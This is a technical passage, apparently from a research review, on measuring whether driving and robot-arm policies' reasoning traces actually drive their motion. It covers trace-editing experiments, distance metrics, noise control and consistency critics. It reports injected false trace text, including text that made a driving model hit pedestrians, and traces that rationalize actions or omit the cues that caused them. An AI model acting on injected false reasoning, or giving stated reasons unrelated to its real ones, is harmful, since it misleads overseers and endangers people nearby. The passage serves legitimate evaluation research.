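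Listing the towel among the objects on the table shouldn't count as giving it as a reason. ECoT routinely writes down object names and positions, so a keyword search would count almost every run as disclosure. The list is still useful because it shows whether the policy detected the towel. The copy trained with the towel in half of each set of demonstrations provides a baseline for how often the traces cite it as a reason when it has no influence. A second object that never predicted either direction would show whether any unfamiliar item on the table disturbs the arm.

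The score should appear alongside f₁ − f₀, because disclosure can improve without behaviour improving. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give its evidence and acknowledge any cues, silent errors on 40 polygon scenes fell from six to none, but the model still chose the endorsed wrong answer 39 times.

Further runs would show whether the towel affects the arm directly or through the trace. With the towel present, the researcher would give the policy a trace written without the towel in view. If the robot still goes left, the towel is influencing the motion directly. If it goes right, the towel had been affecting the motion through the trace, perhaps by changing the stated next step without being given as the reason.

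A driving version could use CausalDriveBench's labels. Researchers would remove a distractor from the recorded images and count the change in the path only if it exceeded the changes caused by reseeding and by an edit that removes nothing. A distractor that passes this test and goes unmentioned in the trace is an undisclosed cue. Researchers could also remove the object cited in the trace. If the path stays the same, the stated reason may be a rationalization, but there may also have been two good reasons to stop. For example, a self-driving car approaching a red light and a stationary car should still brake if either one is removed.

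## How continuous motion changes the measurement

It is easy to tell when a text model switches from option B to option C, but a robot's motion changes slightly almost every time, whether a researcher rewrites the reasoning trace, rewords it or just runs the policy again. The researcher therefore has to choose a distance measure and a threshold for what counts as a change, and separate the effect of an edit from random variation. One intention may also allow several good paths, and a phrase such as "slow down" fits a range of motions. Depending on how a study handles these problems, the same policy can seem to follow its reasoning or ignore it.

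### Wrong turns and nearly unchanged paths

Lin and colleagues tried the same kind of edit on a discrete choice and on a path, using a driving model that reasons before it acts. For navigation in underground car parks, they replaced the trace in every scene with the same passage, which described a right-turn exit sign and ended with the decision to turn right. For paths on open roads, the fixed passage described a silver SUV parked on the right about 15 metres ahead and included an instruction to steer towards it. Both passages came from the model's earlier output, so the style was familiar to the model. In a milder edit, the team kept the model's trace for each scene and reversed only the direction words.

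| Trace the model acted on | Navigation F1 | Path ADE | Error at the last point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 72.14 | 1.83 m | 3.17 m |
| Its own, directions reversed | 16.80 | 1.88 m | 3.27 m |
| Fixed wrong passage | 11.84 | 2.00 m | 3.48 m |

The fixed passage made the navigation score much worse but added only 17 centimetres to the average displacement error (ADE). That increase is unlikely to be due to chance, since the team tested about 16,000 paths and reports a variation of 0.01 metres. Their reliance measure c, the confidence lost when padding replaces the trace, was also much higher for navigation (1.81) than for paths (0.09). Replacing the camera image with a black frame caused a larger loss on paths (0.48) than on navigation (0.25).

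Lin and colleagues conclude that the path depends less on language, because placing points on a road requires precise spatial information that the image supplies. But the path may have responded to the text in a way that ADE didn't capture, or the injected text may have had little to do with the path.

ADE measures the average distance from the human driver's path, so a rise of 0.17 metres isn't the distance the edit moved the model's path. By the triangle inequality, the average distance between the original and edited paths could be anything from 0.17 metres, the difference between the two errors, to 3.83 metres, their sum. For scale, one of the paper's sample outputs is a five-point path that ends 11.73 metres ahead and 1.5 metres to the right. Its mirror image, which veers left, is on average 1.49 metres away, less than the model's ordinary error of 1.83 metres.

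A small rise in ADE can also accompany a noticeable change of direction, because errors in different directions don't simply add up. Suppose the original error of 1.83 metres lay entirely along the road, because the model drove slightly too fast or too slowly, and the wrong text pushed the path sideways. A total error of 2.00 metres would then mean a sideways shift of √(2.00² − 1.83²) = 0.81 metres, more than half the shift in the mirror-image example. Real errors are messier than in this example.

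The injected text could also affect navigation answers more than paths. A navigation trace ends with the answer, so the model can copy it, whereas a path trace contains no coordinates to copy. The milder edit reverses the direction in the navigation trace's final decision, so a model that only copied those words would fail in the same way. The edit therefore does not rule out copying, although Lin and colleagues argue that it does. The team left the instruction intact, and it can name the target, as in "Park near the silver SUV ahead". In scenes where the target was ahead on the right, the fixed passage was nearly correct. Path traces also mention left and right less consistently, so the milder edit altered only some of them.

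The value of 0.09 avoids the problems with ADE, but it measures how much confidence the model loses without its trace rather than how far it follows a wrong one. If c is an average over the points in the path, it could also hide a large effect on the first point. The model writes its path as a series of tokens, and once the first point is off to the left, the later points are easier to predict regardless of the trace. A gain of 0.45 on the first of five points and none on the others would average 0.09.

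The text probably matters less for the path, because the gap between 1.81 and 0.09 is large and doesn't depend on ADE. How much less is still unknown and can't be determined from the 17-centimetre figure.

### Choosing a distance and a threshold

Some decisions affect ADE much more than others. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 50 metres in five seconds, but only 25 if it brakes steadily to a stop in that time. A full lane change moves it sideways by about 3.5 metres. Karnik and colleagues describe Alpamayo 1.5 approaching a yellow left-turn arrow while its trace cited the green light for traffic going straight. A corrected trace made the car brake, and the minimum ADE over six samples fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres. By contrast, a decision to pass a pothole on the other side might barely change ADE.

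Scoring sideways and lengthways error separately, as Foutter and colleagues do, stops the larger error from hiding the smaller one. Errors for robot arms need to be separated further, because a single distance over all seven numbers in DeepThinkVLA's motor commands depends on how the researcher scales them. It makes more sense to treat the gripper as a separate open-or-close outcome, with a margin such as the 2 millimetres that Karnik and colleagues used.

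A threshold turns a distance back into a yes-or-no result, but readers need to know which distance it applies to. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) degraded the camera images for Alpamayo R1 in 1,996 recorded scenes and counted how often the path moved by more than 5 metres. The study edited images rather than traces, but the measurement problem is the same. Darkening the images raised the average displacement error (ADE) by only 0.05 metres, which could be chance, yet 51.7% of the paths moved by more than 5 metres, a change the average did not show.

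The movement was smaller than "5 metres" suggests. The formula squares the distance between the original and altered paths at each of 64 points, adds the squares and takes the square root, so a total of 5 metres means a typical shift of 5/√64, or about 0.6 metres per point. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe 5 metres as enough for a car to cross several lanes at motorway speed. But if a path only just passed the threshold and its shift grew steadily from zero, it would end about 1.1 metres from the original. The average on this measure, about 10 metres, can't be a distance per point either, because the original and altered paths each lay only about 2 metres from the recorded drive.

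The KAIST team's left-or-right test in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* had no threshold, so it counted even tiny offsets. Many borderline cases could have explained Alpamayo 1.5's low agreement, so the team also reported distances. The median endpoints for traces that named left and traces that named right were 0.01 metres apart for Alpamayo 1.5, compared with 7.06 metres for AutoVLA on the DriveLM dataset. Alpamayo's traces therefore gave almost no information about where its paths typically ended.

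### Separating an edit from random variation

Many robot policies generate their motion from random noise, so two runs with identical inputs can differ. *Boltz-Flow* (2026) reports that the same frozen policy produced action chunks with substantially different errors when given different noise samples. In *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (2026), some noise samples led to success and others to failure at the same task in the same scene. If a policy fails once after its chain of thought is edited, the edit may therefore not have caused the failure.

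The usual remedy is to give both runs the same noise. *PICA-WAM* (2026), which measures how changes such as lighting and camera angle affect robot policies, uses one noise seed for every version of a given moment. It also calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole moments, which is sensible because five altered views of one moment aren't five independent pieces of evidence.

Resetting the seed may not keep the action decoder's noise the same when the policy also writes text. A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, and the policy uses some of them to choose the words of its trace. If the decoder then draws from the same sequence, a trace a few words longer gives it different noise. This could affect one of Priyadershi and Frtunikj's main results, that paths moved 5.3 times as far when the trace changed as when it stayed the same. They reset the seed before each run, but unless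 the decoder drew its noise separately, part of that difference may reflect new noise in the runs where the trace changed.

Some policies also add fresh noise at every step of generation, as in *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026). For these policies, matching only the starting noise would leave the later noise uncontrolled.

Perfectly matched noise also has a drawback. Because an unedited rerun gives exactly the same path, even a changed comma can appear to have an effect. Pairs of reseeded or paraphrased runs provide a useful threshold, such as the distance that only one pair in 20 exceeds.

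Subtracting one average distance from another, as the KAIST team did with paraphrases, can understate the effect of a change in meaning. Suppose new wording shifts a path 1 metre along the road and a new meaning shifts it another 0.5 metres to the side. An edit that changes both moves the path √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12 metres from the original. Subtracting the paraphrase's 1 metre leaves 0.12 metres, about a quarter of the 0.5 metres caused by the new meaning. Comparing the direction of movement at each point avoids this error.

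### A worked example

Suppose a car's trace includes an instruction to nudge left around a puddle, and a researcher changes "left" to "right". The recorded human driver went straight through the puddle. Each pair of numbers below gives the car's position in metres forward and metres left, so a negative second number means the car is to the right. Paths A and B use the original trace with different noise, and path E uses the edited trace with the same noise as B.

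| Point | Recorded drive | A: "left", first noise | B: "left", second noise | E: "right", second noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 0) | (5.15, 0.20) | (5.15, 0.30) | (4.85, −0.20) |
| 2 | (10, 0) | (10.25, 0.60) | (10.25, 0.80) | (9.75, −0.60) |
| 3 | (15, 0) | (15.40, 0.75) | (15.40, 1.05) | (14.60, −0.75) |
| 4 | (20, 0) | (20.45, 0.60) | (20.45, 0.80) | (19.55, −0.60) |

Paths A and E both have an ADE of 0.625 metres from the recorded drive. The difference in ADE is zero, even though the edit made the car pass the puddle on the other side. The edited path even seems better than path B, which has an ADE of 0.80 metres.

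The distances from A to E at the four points are 0.5, 1.3, 1.7 and 1.5 metres, an average of 1.25. They reflect both the edit and the new noise. The change from A to B comes from noise alone and averages 0.2 metres. Subtracting this from 1.25 gives 1.05 metres, but that ignores direction. In this case, the new noise pushed the path left and partly offset the edit.

To keep the directions, subtract the movement from A to B from the movement from A to E at each point. This leaves the movement from B to E, which is (−0.3, −0.5), (−0.5, −1.4), (−0.8, −1.8) and (−0.9, −1.4). The next step is to project it onto the direction the new text implies. If u is an arrow of length 1 in that direction, bₖ and eₖ are the positions on paths B and E at point k, and T is the number of points, the signed effect is

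s = (1/T) Σₖ u · (eₖ − bₖ)

For "right", u is (0, −1), so s = (0.5 + 1.4 + 1.8 + 1.4)/4 = 1.275 metres. The edit moved the path to the right, which matches the text. It also left the car 0.625 metres further back on average, although the text contained nothing about speed. A researcher should report that side effect separately.

One pair of paths is weak evidence, so the calculation needs many scenes and noise samples. If an edit pushed half the paths right and half left by the same amount, the average distance would be large but the average s would be zero. The policy would be sensitive to the text without following it, as Karnik and colleagues concluded for DeepThinkVLA.

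### Several good paths and loose words

A trace can include "go around the van" without specifying a side. If a policy goes left in half its runs and right in the other half, the average path goes straight into the van. Counting the runs on each side is better than averaging the paths, because editing the trace could change the proportions without producing any new paths.

*Is Success All You Need?* (2026) raises a similar issue for robot arms. An arm may complete a task with one clean grasp, or it may fumble the grasp, recover and finish by a longer, jerkier route. When the lighting changed on LIBERO-Goal, the variation in gripper movement among π0.5's successful runs fell by 28%. A test that examines only successful runs can't show whether the arm became more consistent or whether the runs that needed a recovery now failed and dropped out of the comparison.

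Minimum ADE, which scores only the closest sample, also works badly when there are several possible paths. If a wrong trace sends five of six samples the wrong way, the score can stay the same because it depends only on the sixth.

A better score would compare the motion with a path that suits the new text. For some of their questions, Chembu and colleagues built reference paths for an altered version of the scene and checked that these avoided collisions and stayed on the drivable surface. A researcher could build one path for the original trace and one for the edited trace, then calculate

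g = ADE(e, old reference) − ADE(e, new reference)

where e is the edited path. A positive g means the motion is closer to what the new text calls for. With several acceptable references for each trace, the score would use the nearest one.

Loose wording such as "slow down" is hard to check against a car's motion because it gives a direction but no amount. A car that brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared and one that brakes at 4 both slow down, but after two seconds they are 1 metre and 8 metres behind a car that kept its speed. A threshold of 2 metres would count only the second as following the trace. Nguyen and colleagues accept more than one motion for such phrases. A more demanding test would replace the trace with "slow slightly", "slow down" and "brake hard" in turn. A policy that follows the meaning should brake harder each time, while one that reacts to a keyword might brake equally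 hard for all three.

A rule that counts any drop in speed as braking is too easy to pass. Karnik and colleagues compared a car's average speed over the half-second up to a braking statement with the lowest of three half-second averages from the following second. They counted the statement as followed if the later average was lower. If the car held its speed apart from small, independent fluctuations, the first of the four averages would be the lowest only a quarter of the time, so the car would appear to follow three statements in four. The later windows overlap, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Applying the same rule at moments with no braking statement would show how often the car passes by chance.

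### Reasoning while the robot moves

A policy often plans more motion than it carries out. The policy in *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* generates 50 steps but executes only the first five before taking a new observation. A distance computed over all 50 steps would mostly measure motion the robot never carries out, though the later steps may show a planned movement that the first five don't. Alpamayo's path covers about six seconds, and its last points usually contribute most to ADE because errors grow with distance. A study should therefore score the executed part separately from the full plan.

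Because the policy writes a new trace before each chunk of actions, a single edit may last only a fraction of a second. Repeating one fixed passage would prolong the edit, but the text would still read "pick up the bowl" after the arm had picked it up. Applying the same rule to each new trace, as Trinh and colleagues did with their object swaps, lets the text change as the task progresses.

Even an unedited trace can be mistimed relative to the motion. In VLADriveBench, for example, Alpamayo's traces called for braking late. Computing time adds to the lag. Karnik and colleagues' steering method took 2.27 seconds per decision with Alpamayo 1.5, about 81% longer than the policy normally takes, so an ordinary decision took roughly 1.3 seconds on their hardware. A car at 50 km/h covers about 17 metres in that time. A simulator can be paused while the policy writes its trace, but real traffic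 keeps moving. Faster systems will shorten the delay, and *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* identifies reasoning as the first part to speed up.

A researcher can look for this lag by comparing each trace with the motion at several moments before and after it. If statements about braking match the speed changes of the previous second better than those of the next, the text is mostly describing motion already under way. A better match with later motion would be consistent with the text influencing the car's motion, but wouldn't prove it, because the text and the motion could both come from the same image.

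In closed loop, small effects can grow or disappear. A consistent push of 2 centimetres per chunk adds up to 1 metre over 50 chunks if nothing corrects it. Independent pushes of the same size, each in a random direction along one line, typically add up to only about 14 centimetres (2 × √50). A weak but consistent influence may therefore show up only over a longer drive. The false-obstacle text in VLADriveBench had such an effect. The car fell behind by a distance roughly proportional to the square of time, as it would under steady, gentle braking.

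Feedback from the cameras can also hide an effect. If a car drifts sideways, the new images show that it is off-centre in the lane, and it can steer back. If it falls 10 metres behind where it would otherwise have been, the images show nothing wrong, so it doesn't catch up. A text edit could therefore influence steering and speed equally in each prediction, yet have a lasting effect only on speed. Open-loop results show the edit's immediate influence, while closed-loop results show what remains after these corrections.

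Open-loop and closed-loop tests need separate controls. Nguyen and colleagues' re-injection control had no effect on Alpamayo 1.5 in open loop, but in closed loop the car ended up 0.6 metres behind. That gap may be due to chance, but an edit that moved the car half a metre would be hard to distinguish from the control.

### What a sound test must report

Repeating Lin and colleagues' path experiment with better measurements could show how much of the contrast with navigation is real. The report should include:

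- **The edit:** the exact text, how many traces it changed, whether it contradicted the instruction or the scene, and whether it applied once or before every action chunk.
- **The movement:** the distance between the edited path and the policy's own unedited path, given separately for sideways and lengthways movement, and for the executed steps and the full plan.
- **The baselines:** the same distances for re-injected, paraphrased and reseeded runs, with a threshold chosen before the test.
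- **The direction:** the signed effect in metres and the share of runs in which the decision reversed, with intervals that treat each scene as one unit.
- **The setting:** open or closed loop, the delay between trace and motion, and the number of noise samples per scene.

The signed effect also needs to be divided by the shift the text calls for, to show how fully the policy complied. The KAIST team's strongest edit moved Alpamayo 1.5's path 0.64 metres, which could be all that "nudge right" calls for, even though it is only about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras moved the path. In the puddle example, if "right" called for a shift of 1.5 metres, the policy's 1.275 metres would be 85% of it.

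To compare paths directly with navigation answers, Lin and colleagues could classify each path as left, right or straight, using only scenes where the injected text contradicts the original decision. If most paths switched to the injected direction, they would depend strongly on the text even though ADE rose only slightly. If few paths switched but the navigation answers did, the paths would depend on the text much less than the answers do.

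## Whether physical consequences make faithfulness easier to verify

A text model can give a false reason for its answer without anything outside the text contradicting it. A robot's reasoning trace often contains claims about the physical world, which sensors can check. If the trace states that the gripper is about to release a cup, the gripper's measured width will show whether it opened. This could make reasoning easier to verify in robots than in text models. But a faithful trace must also reflect why the robot acted, which sensors don't record.

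### Claims that a sensor can check

*PLanAR* (2026), a planning system for robot arms, detects errors by comparing the scene with the expected effect of each step. In one test, the arm had to put three fruits in a bowl, and a person took the second fruit out of the gripper and returned it to the table. The system detected the missing fruit, made a new plan and finished the task. A version without these checks carried on as if the arm still held the fruit.

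Some physical claims, such as that a robot has grasped an object, are harder to check than they seem. If the gripper's fingers stop before fully closing, they have met something, but it may be the rim of a bowl that stays on the table when the gripper lifts. *RoboVerify* (2026) warns the controlling model that an obstructed gripper doesn't prove a retained grasp and instructs it to compare the object's movement with the intended effect.

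Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning to Action*, trained a policy to make its motion match its reasoning trace. The trace gives the intended movement, rotation and gripper state as numbers, and the point in the camera image where the gripper should end up. The policy generates eight candidate motions from different random noise, and training favours noise that leads to motions matching the trace. Agreement between the trace and the motion on the gripper's state rose from 69.8% to 91.8%, and the average gap between stated and generated movement fell from 0.401 to 0.171 centimetres.

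The check on the end point uses an image that the model predicts, not one from a camera, so it is less independent than it sounds. The network that predicts the image has no access to the trace, so it can't copy the stated point, but it can still be wrong about where the motion leads. Subgoals and long-term plans are the parts of a trace that come closest to giving reasons, but Zhang and colleagues leave them to future work.

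### DeepThinkVLA's stated grasps and releases

Karnik and colleagues compared DeepThinkVLA's traces with its finger movements for both grasps and releases. In their 1,509 LIBERO-Plus episodes, 81% of the traces specified one or the other. They repeated the measurement while steering the policy towards more accurate traces.

| Finger movement in the next ten steps | Policy's own traces | Steered traces |
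|---|---|---|
| More than 2 mm in the stated direction | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| More than 2 mm in the opposite direction | 14.9% | 10.4% |
| No movement beyond 2 mm | 76.1% | 75.6% |

A ten-step window is too short for most of these claims. Suppose an attempt lasts 120 steps, so the policy writes 12 traces, and about ten of them claim a grasp or release. To move one object, the fingers must close once and open once. If each movement fits into one window, only two of the ten claims can count as followed, even if the arm carries out every trace at the right moment. The other 80% would count as "no movement", so the measured 76.1% isn't evidence that the policy ignores its trace.

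Measuring finger width can also miss a command that the arm carried out. Once the fingers have closed around a bottle, a further command to grip it can't narrow them by another 2 millimetres, so this would count as no movement even though the policy was doing what its trace described.

Movements in the opposite direction are harder to explain, but the scoring rule suggests a possible cause. For a release, Karnik and colleagues used the widest finger position in the chunk. If even that position was more than 2 millimetres narrower than the one before the trace, the fingers must have been closing from the first recorded step. An earlier chunk may have started a grasp that was still finishing when the new trace described the coming release. The previous chunk's commands would show how often this happened.

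A fairer test would compare each statement with the next finger movement, however much later it came. It would also need a baseline to estimate how much of the 9.0% is coincidence. One option is to measure how often the same movements agree with traces from random moments in other attempts at the task.

Steering raised agreement between the text and the gripper's movements, but the fingers moved about as often as before. The gripper may have responded to the better text, or the text may have become a better description of movements that would have happened anyway. Steering turned about as many successes into failures (77) as failures into successes (68), and the team found that replacing the trace didn't push the arm in the direction the words implied. Both results favour the second explanation, in which agreement improves because the text changes to fit the motion.

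### Fewer collisions with steered traces

The same steering method gave a different result on Alpamayo 1.5. Karnik and colleagues trained a separate "value model" to estimate, from the camera images and the part of the trace written so far, whether the finished trace would be correct. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the method adjusts the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens:

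p_new(w) ∝ p(w) exp[β(g(w) − ḡ)]

p(w) is the policy's own probability for token w, and g(w) is the value model's log-odds of a correct trace if w comes next. ḡ is the average of g over the ten candidates, and β sets how strong the steering is. The policy's weights stay the same, and the finished trace goes to the action decoder as usual.

The team compared this with a simpler method that generates four complete traces and uses the one with the highest score from the value model. Claude Opus 5 judged 730 traces for correctness. The driving tests were closed-loop simulations based on 888 recorded clips, including 300 hard clips on which the unsteered car had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path.

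| | Unsteered | Best of four | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 75.9% | 85.9% | 90.0% |
| Collisions, all 888 clips | 16.22% | 16.33% | 15.32% |
| Collisions, 300 hard clips | 15.33% | 15.33% | 10.67% |
| Close encounters, 300 hard clips | 5.00% | 3.67% | 6.00% |

On the hard clips, collisions fell from 46 to 32, a statistically significant change. Most of that benefit disappears in the full set. Judging by the percentages, collisions on the other 588 clips rose from 98 to 104, though that increase could easily be chance. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored correctness lower on a sample of 100 scenes, but its scores also improved, from 67.8% to 79.5%.

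Some of the unsteered car's bad drives were bad luck, so choosing the hard clips by how badly it drove favours any later run. This may have inflated the improvement in path error, measured by the average maximum distance from the recorded drive, which fell from 67.33 to 59.56 metres. The bias is less of a concern for collisions, because the unsteered car crashed no more often on the hard clips than overall, and the best-of-four method didn't reduce collisions on the same clips.

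This is better evidence of faithfulness than agreement alone, because steering is an intervention. The policy and clips were the same, so the difference in collisions suggests that the words affected the driving. It doesn't show that the car responded to the reasons in the trace. Steering more than doubled the number of braking statements on the hard clips, from 2,701 to 6,066, and the average amount by which the car exceeded the recorded driver's speed fell from 2.57 to 2.27 metres per second. A slower car may crash less often even if it slows for the wrong reasons. Adding the same number of braking statements at random moments would show how much the content and timing of the corrections mattered.

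Karnik and colleagues also report that the total change in speed after braking statements went from −8.4 to −24.0 metres per second. If these totals cover all 300 clips, each statement came with a slowdown of only 3 or 4 millimetres per second. If they are averages per clip, the slowdown per statement was about 1 metre per second, which a passenger would notice. Either way, most of the extra slowing came from more statements, not from a stronger response to each one.

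### Choosing a motion that matches the plan

*Do What You Say*, from October 2025, uses physical consequences to choose the robot's motions as well as to check them against its plan. Its policy writes a short plan, such as picking up the soup, and generates up to ten candidate motions. A simulator predicts the result of each one. The vision-language model GPT-4o compares the predicted final image with the plan, and the robot carries out the first motion whose image matches.

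The method suits a policy whose plans are more reliable than its movements. In one test on familiar tasks, the written plans were always correct, and most failures came from the robot's movements. The checks raised success on these tasks by up to 8 percentage points, to between 94% and 97%. When the camera angle and background changed, success was 45%, more than 17 points above the next-best method. On new combinations of familiar skills, increasing the number of candidates from one to ten raised success by about 15 points.

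The paper describes the result as more faithful reasoning, but it defines faithfulness as the motion achieving what the plan describes, which is reasoning-action agreement. Suppose the plan is to reach for the soup, but the policy ignores it and reaches for the soup or the cream cheese with equal probability. The chance that at least one of ten attempts goes for the soup is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. A good verifier will nearly always find a motion that matches the plan, even though the plan influenced none of the candidates.

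The plan affects the robot's final action because the verifier uses it to choose among candidate motions. If someone changed "soup" to "cream cheese" in the plan, the system would probably pick a different motion. The system as a whole may therefore follow the text even if the policy inside it doesn't. But the gain in success could also come from rejecting failed attempts. A verifier that checked candidates against the task instruction instead of the written plan would separate the two effects, but the paper's main comparisons don't include one.

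Predicting consequences is also much easier in simulation, where the software can copy the current scene exactly and try each motion in a copy. A real robot would need a learned world model or a detailed digital replica. In *Verify2Act* (2026), verification depended heavily on which learned world model the robot used. With one model, the robot couldn't verify 38% of its plans within the allowed number of attempts and carried them out anyway. These unverified plans succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for the verified ones. The paper's own model ranked a correct plan first in 71% of 42 real scenes, against 24% for the other model and 6% for chance.

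### Shared causes and mechanical failures

Agreement between a model's trace and its output is weak evidence of faithfulness in any model, because both can follow from the same input. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this problem in text models, where a trace may correlate strongly with an answer that the model computed directly from the prompt. The problem is worse for robots, because the scene often allows only one sensible action. For example, ORION's traces agreed closely with its driving, although their meaning had no detectable influence on the driving.

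Disagreement between a trace and the robot's behavior is ambiguous too, because a robot can fail at what it was trying to do. If a trace describes lifting a cup and the cup slips, the trace may still have been faithful. *Verify2Act* separates failures of planning from failures of execution, in which the plan was right but a skill such as grasping failed. In *In-Context VLA* (2026), control errors made up 69.4% of the remaining failures in a policy that used tools to locate objects. A text model doesn't have to carry out its answer physically, so a mismatch between its reasoning and its answer is easier to interpret.

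Comparing the trace with the motor command rather than the outcome removes some of this ambiguity. If the policy commanded the fingers to close, it attempted the grasp whether or not the cup slipped. But a single command may fit several intentions. Moving the hand a centimetre to the left could be the start of a reach for the cup or for the bowl behind it, and telling which requires watching the next few seconds of movement.

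### Tests that a real robot can't repeat

A researcher can give a text model the same question a thousand times, changing one word of the trace each time. Simulated robots allow this too. Trinh and colleagues report that repeated runs of their full evaluation gave byte-identical results. On a physical robot, an object will be a few millimetres from where it was in the previous run, the light will have changed, and the gripper pads will have worn slightly. The researcher can't repeat exactly the same situation with different text, so the effect of an edit has to be distinguished from the effects of these other changes.

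Measuring how an edited trace changes a policy's success rate takes many trials. Suppose a policy succeeds 80% of the time and an edited trace lowers this to 70%. By the usual formula, a test needs about 290 attempts per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 trials per task on their real robot, which is typical of such work but enough to detect only large differences.

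Open-loop tests on a real robot's recorded images are a partial solution, because they can be repeated exactly if the decoder's noise is kept the same. But a recording can't show what would have happened next, and seeing that was the main advantage of having a body.

The most informative edits are also the most dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues gave Alpamayo 1.5 false text about a clear road, a test nobody could responsibly repeat on a street. Simulation is safe, but its artificial images may exaggerate the text's influence. It is also unknown whether the effects Trinh and colleagues measured would be as large with physical cameras and arms.

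### Consistency without dependence

Foutter and colleagues tried to get further by checking the whole trace, including the steps between the scene and the decision. Each check R(u, v) is 1 if step v is consistent with an earlier step u, and 0 if it isn't. The score for a trace τ is the product of the five checks:

F(τ) = Π R(u, v)

A single inconsistency therefore gives a score of zero. They prove in two steps that a policy whose decisions really pass through its trace will always score 1. First, the policy generates each stage from the one directly before it, so adjacent stages are consistent. Second, stages further apart, such as the justification and the final path, are also consistent, because information from the first can reach the second only through the stages between them.

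A faithful trace must be consistent with the robot's actions, but consistency doesn't prove faithfulness, because a policy can write a trace that matches its actions without using the trace to choose them.

Even the claim that a faithful policy must pass the check rests on an assumption about meaning. A policy that always accelerated after writing "yield" would fail the check, although it would generate its motion from its trace, as the proof requires. The proof excludes such policies by assuming that each stage follows sensibly from the one before. That is reasonable if a faithful trace has to be understandable to a reader. But a failed check doesn't show that the text had no effect, since the text might affect the motion in a way unrelated to its meaning.

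To use these checks in training, the team built a critic called Pinocchio, a small vision-language model that classifies each link as consistent or inconsistent. They trained it on data from 40,000 driving records, some with deliberate contradictions, that Gemini 3.1 Pro had labelled. On 100 of these records, Gemini's labels matched the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent cases, ranged from 78% to 94%. It was least reliable at judging whether the scene description supported the justification.

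The team then used reinforcement learning with different rewards to train versions of one driving planner and tested them on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

| Reward in training | Average displacement error | All five links consistent | Path fits the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Path accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Path more likely with its own trace than with a swapped one | 4.20 m | 43.9% | 58.3% |
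| General model comparing the output with a reference trace | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Path accuracy plus Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio produced the most consistent traces but increased path error by about 4% compared with training for path accuracy alone. Gemini generated both the labels used to train the critic and the final scores, so part of the gain in consistency may be specific to how Gemini rates it. The human check reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it.

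Of the five rewards, the one for preferring the planner's own trace to a swapped one comes closest to rewarding dependence on the trace, yet it led to almost the same consistency as the reward for path accuracy. Either the reward failed to make the planner depend more on its text, or dependence and consistency can improve separately. Foutter and colleagues don't report results from replacing the Pinocchio-trained planner's trace, which would show whether its more consistent traces also had more influence on its driving.

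### Hazards added to real scenes

Foutter and colleagues also tested whether each planner's trace and path responded appropriately to a change in the scene. They used an image model to add one hazard to each of 66 German scenes, such as a fire on the road, a car driving the wrong way or a falling cyclist. Gemini compared each planner's output before and after the edit. A trace got full marks if it identified the hazard and stated a suitable response, and a path got full marks if it changed appropriately. The overall mark required the trace and path to be consistent with each other and with the hazard.

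| Planner | Trace responded | Path responded | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained with a general judge | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained for path accuracy | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

In one scene with an added cyclist, Alpamayo's trace included a plan to yield, but the planned path turned without slowing. The planner trained for path accuracy produced text calling for it to slow down, then a plan to speed up. A reader who saw only the text would have been reassured in both cases, but the planned motion clearly shows the problem.

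The paper reports that the Pinocchio planner's overall score is 1.6 times Alpamayo's, but the scores are 7.6% and 4.6% of 66 scenes, or five scenes and three, and that difference could easily be chance. The Pinocchio planner's trace responded in 12 scenes and its path in 21. If the two responses were unrelated, they would still occur together in about four scenes, so the five overall successes are hardly evidence of a link. None of the planners was trained on AI-generated images, and Foutter and colleagues treat the results as directional, not as a measure of driving ability.

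Adding a cyclist to a scene shows whether the planner responds to the cyclist. If the path stays the same, a trace that explains the path by citing the cyclist is wrong about the reason. If the path changes in a way that matches the trace, that doesn't show that the trace caused the change, even if the same thing happens in thousands of scenes.

### When the trace is wrong

A policy that follows its trace will also follow the trace's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues call this the faithfulness–robustness tradeoff. False text could make Alpamayo 1.5 hit pedestrians, but not a stopped car, which was more visible. ORION was insensitive to the meaning of the text, which protected it from false claims but made its traces useless as explanations.

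*In-Context VLA* describes the same problem on a robot arm. The policy misjudged which way a door would swing, wrote the wrong direction in its trace and approached the door from the wrong side. The attempt failed at the first step. From the same starting point, a version that received the measured positions of the gripper and the object, but no prediction about the door, avoided the mistake.

The benefit of following a trace depends on how often the trace is right. Let q be the share of correct traces. Let s₁ be the success rate when the policy follows a correct trace, s₂ the rate when it follows a wrong one, and s₀ the rate when it ignores the trace. Following the trace is better on average if

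q > (s₀ − s₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

Suppose a car handles 90% of hazards if it ignores its trace, 98% if it follows a correct one and 50% if it follows a wrong one. Following the trace then helps only if more than 0.40/0.48, or 83%, of traces are correct. With these invented success rates, following the trace would do harm at Alpamayo's 75.9% correct traces but would help at the 90.0% achieved by steering. The calculation assumes that the car does equally well without its trace in every scene. In practice, a scene that leads to a wrong trace may also cause errors in the part of the policy that works directly from the images, and ignoring the trace would then help less.

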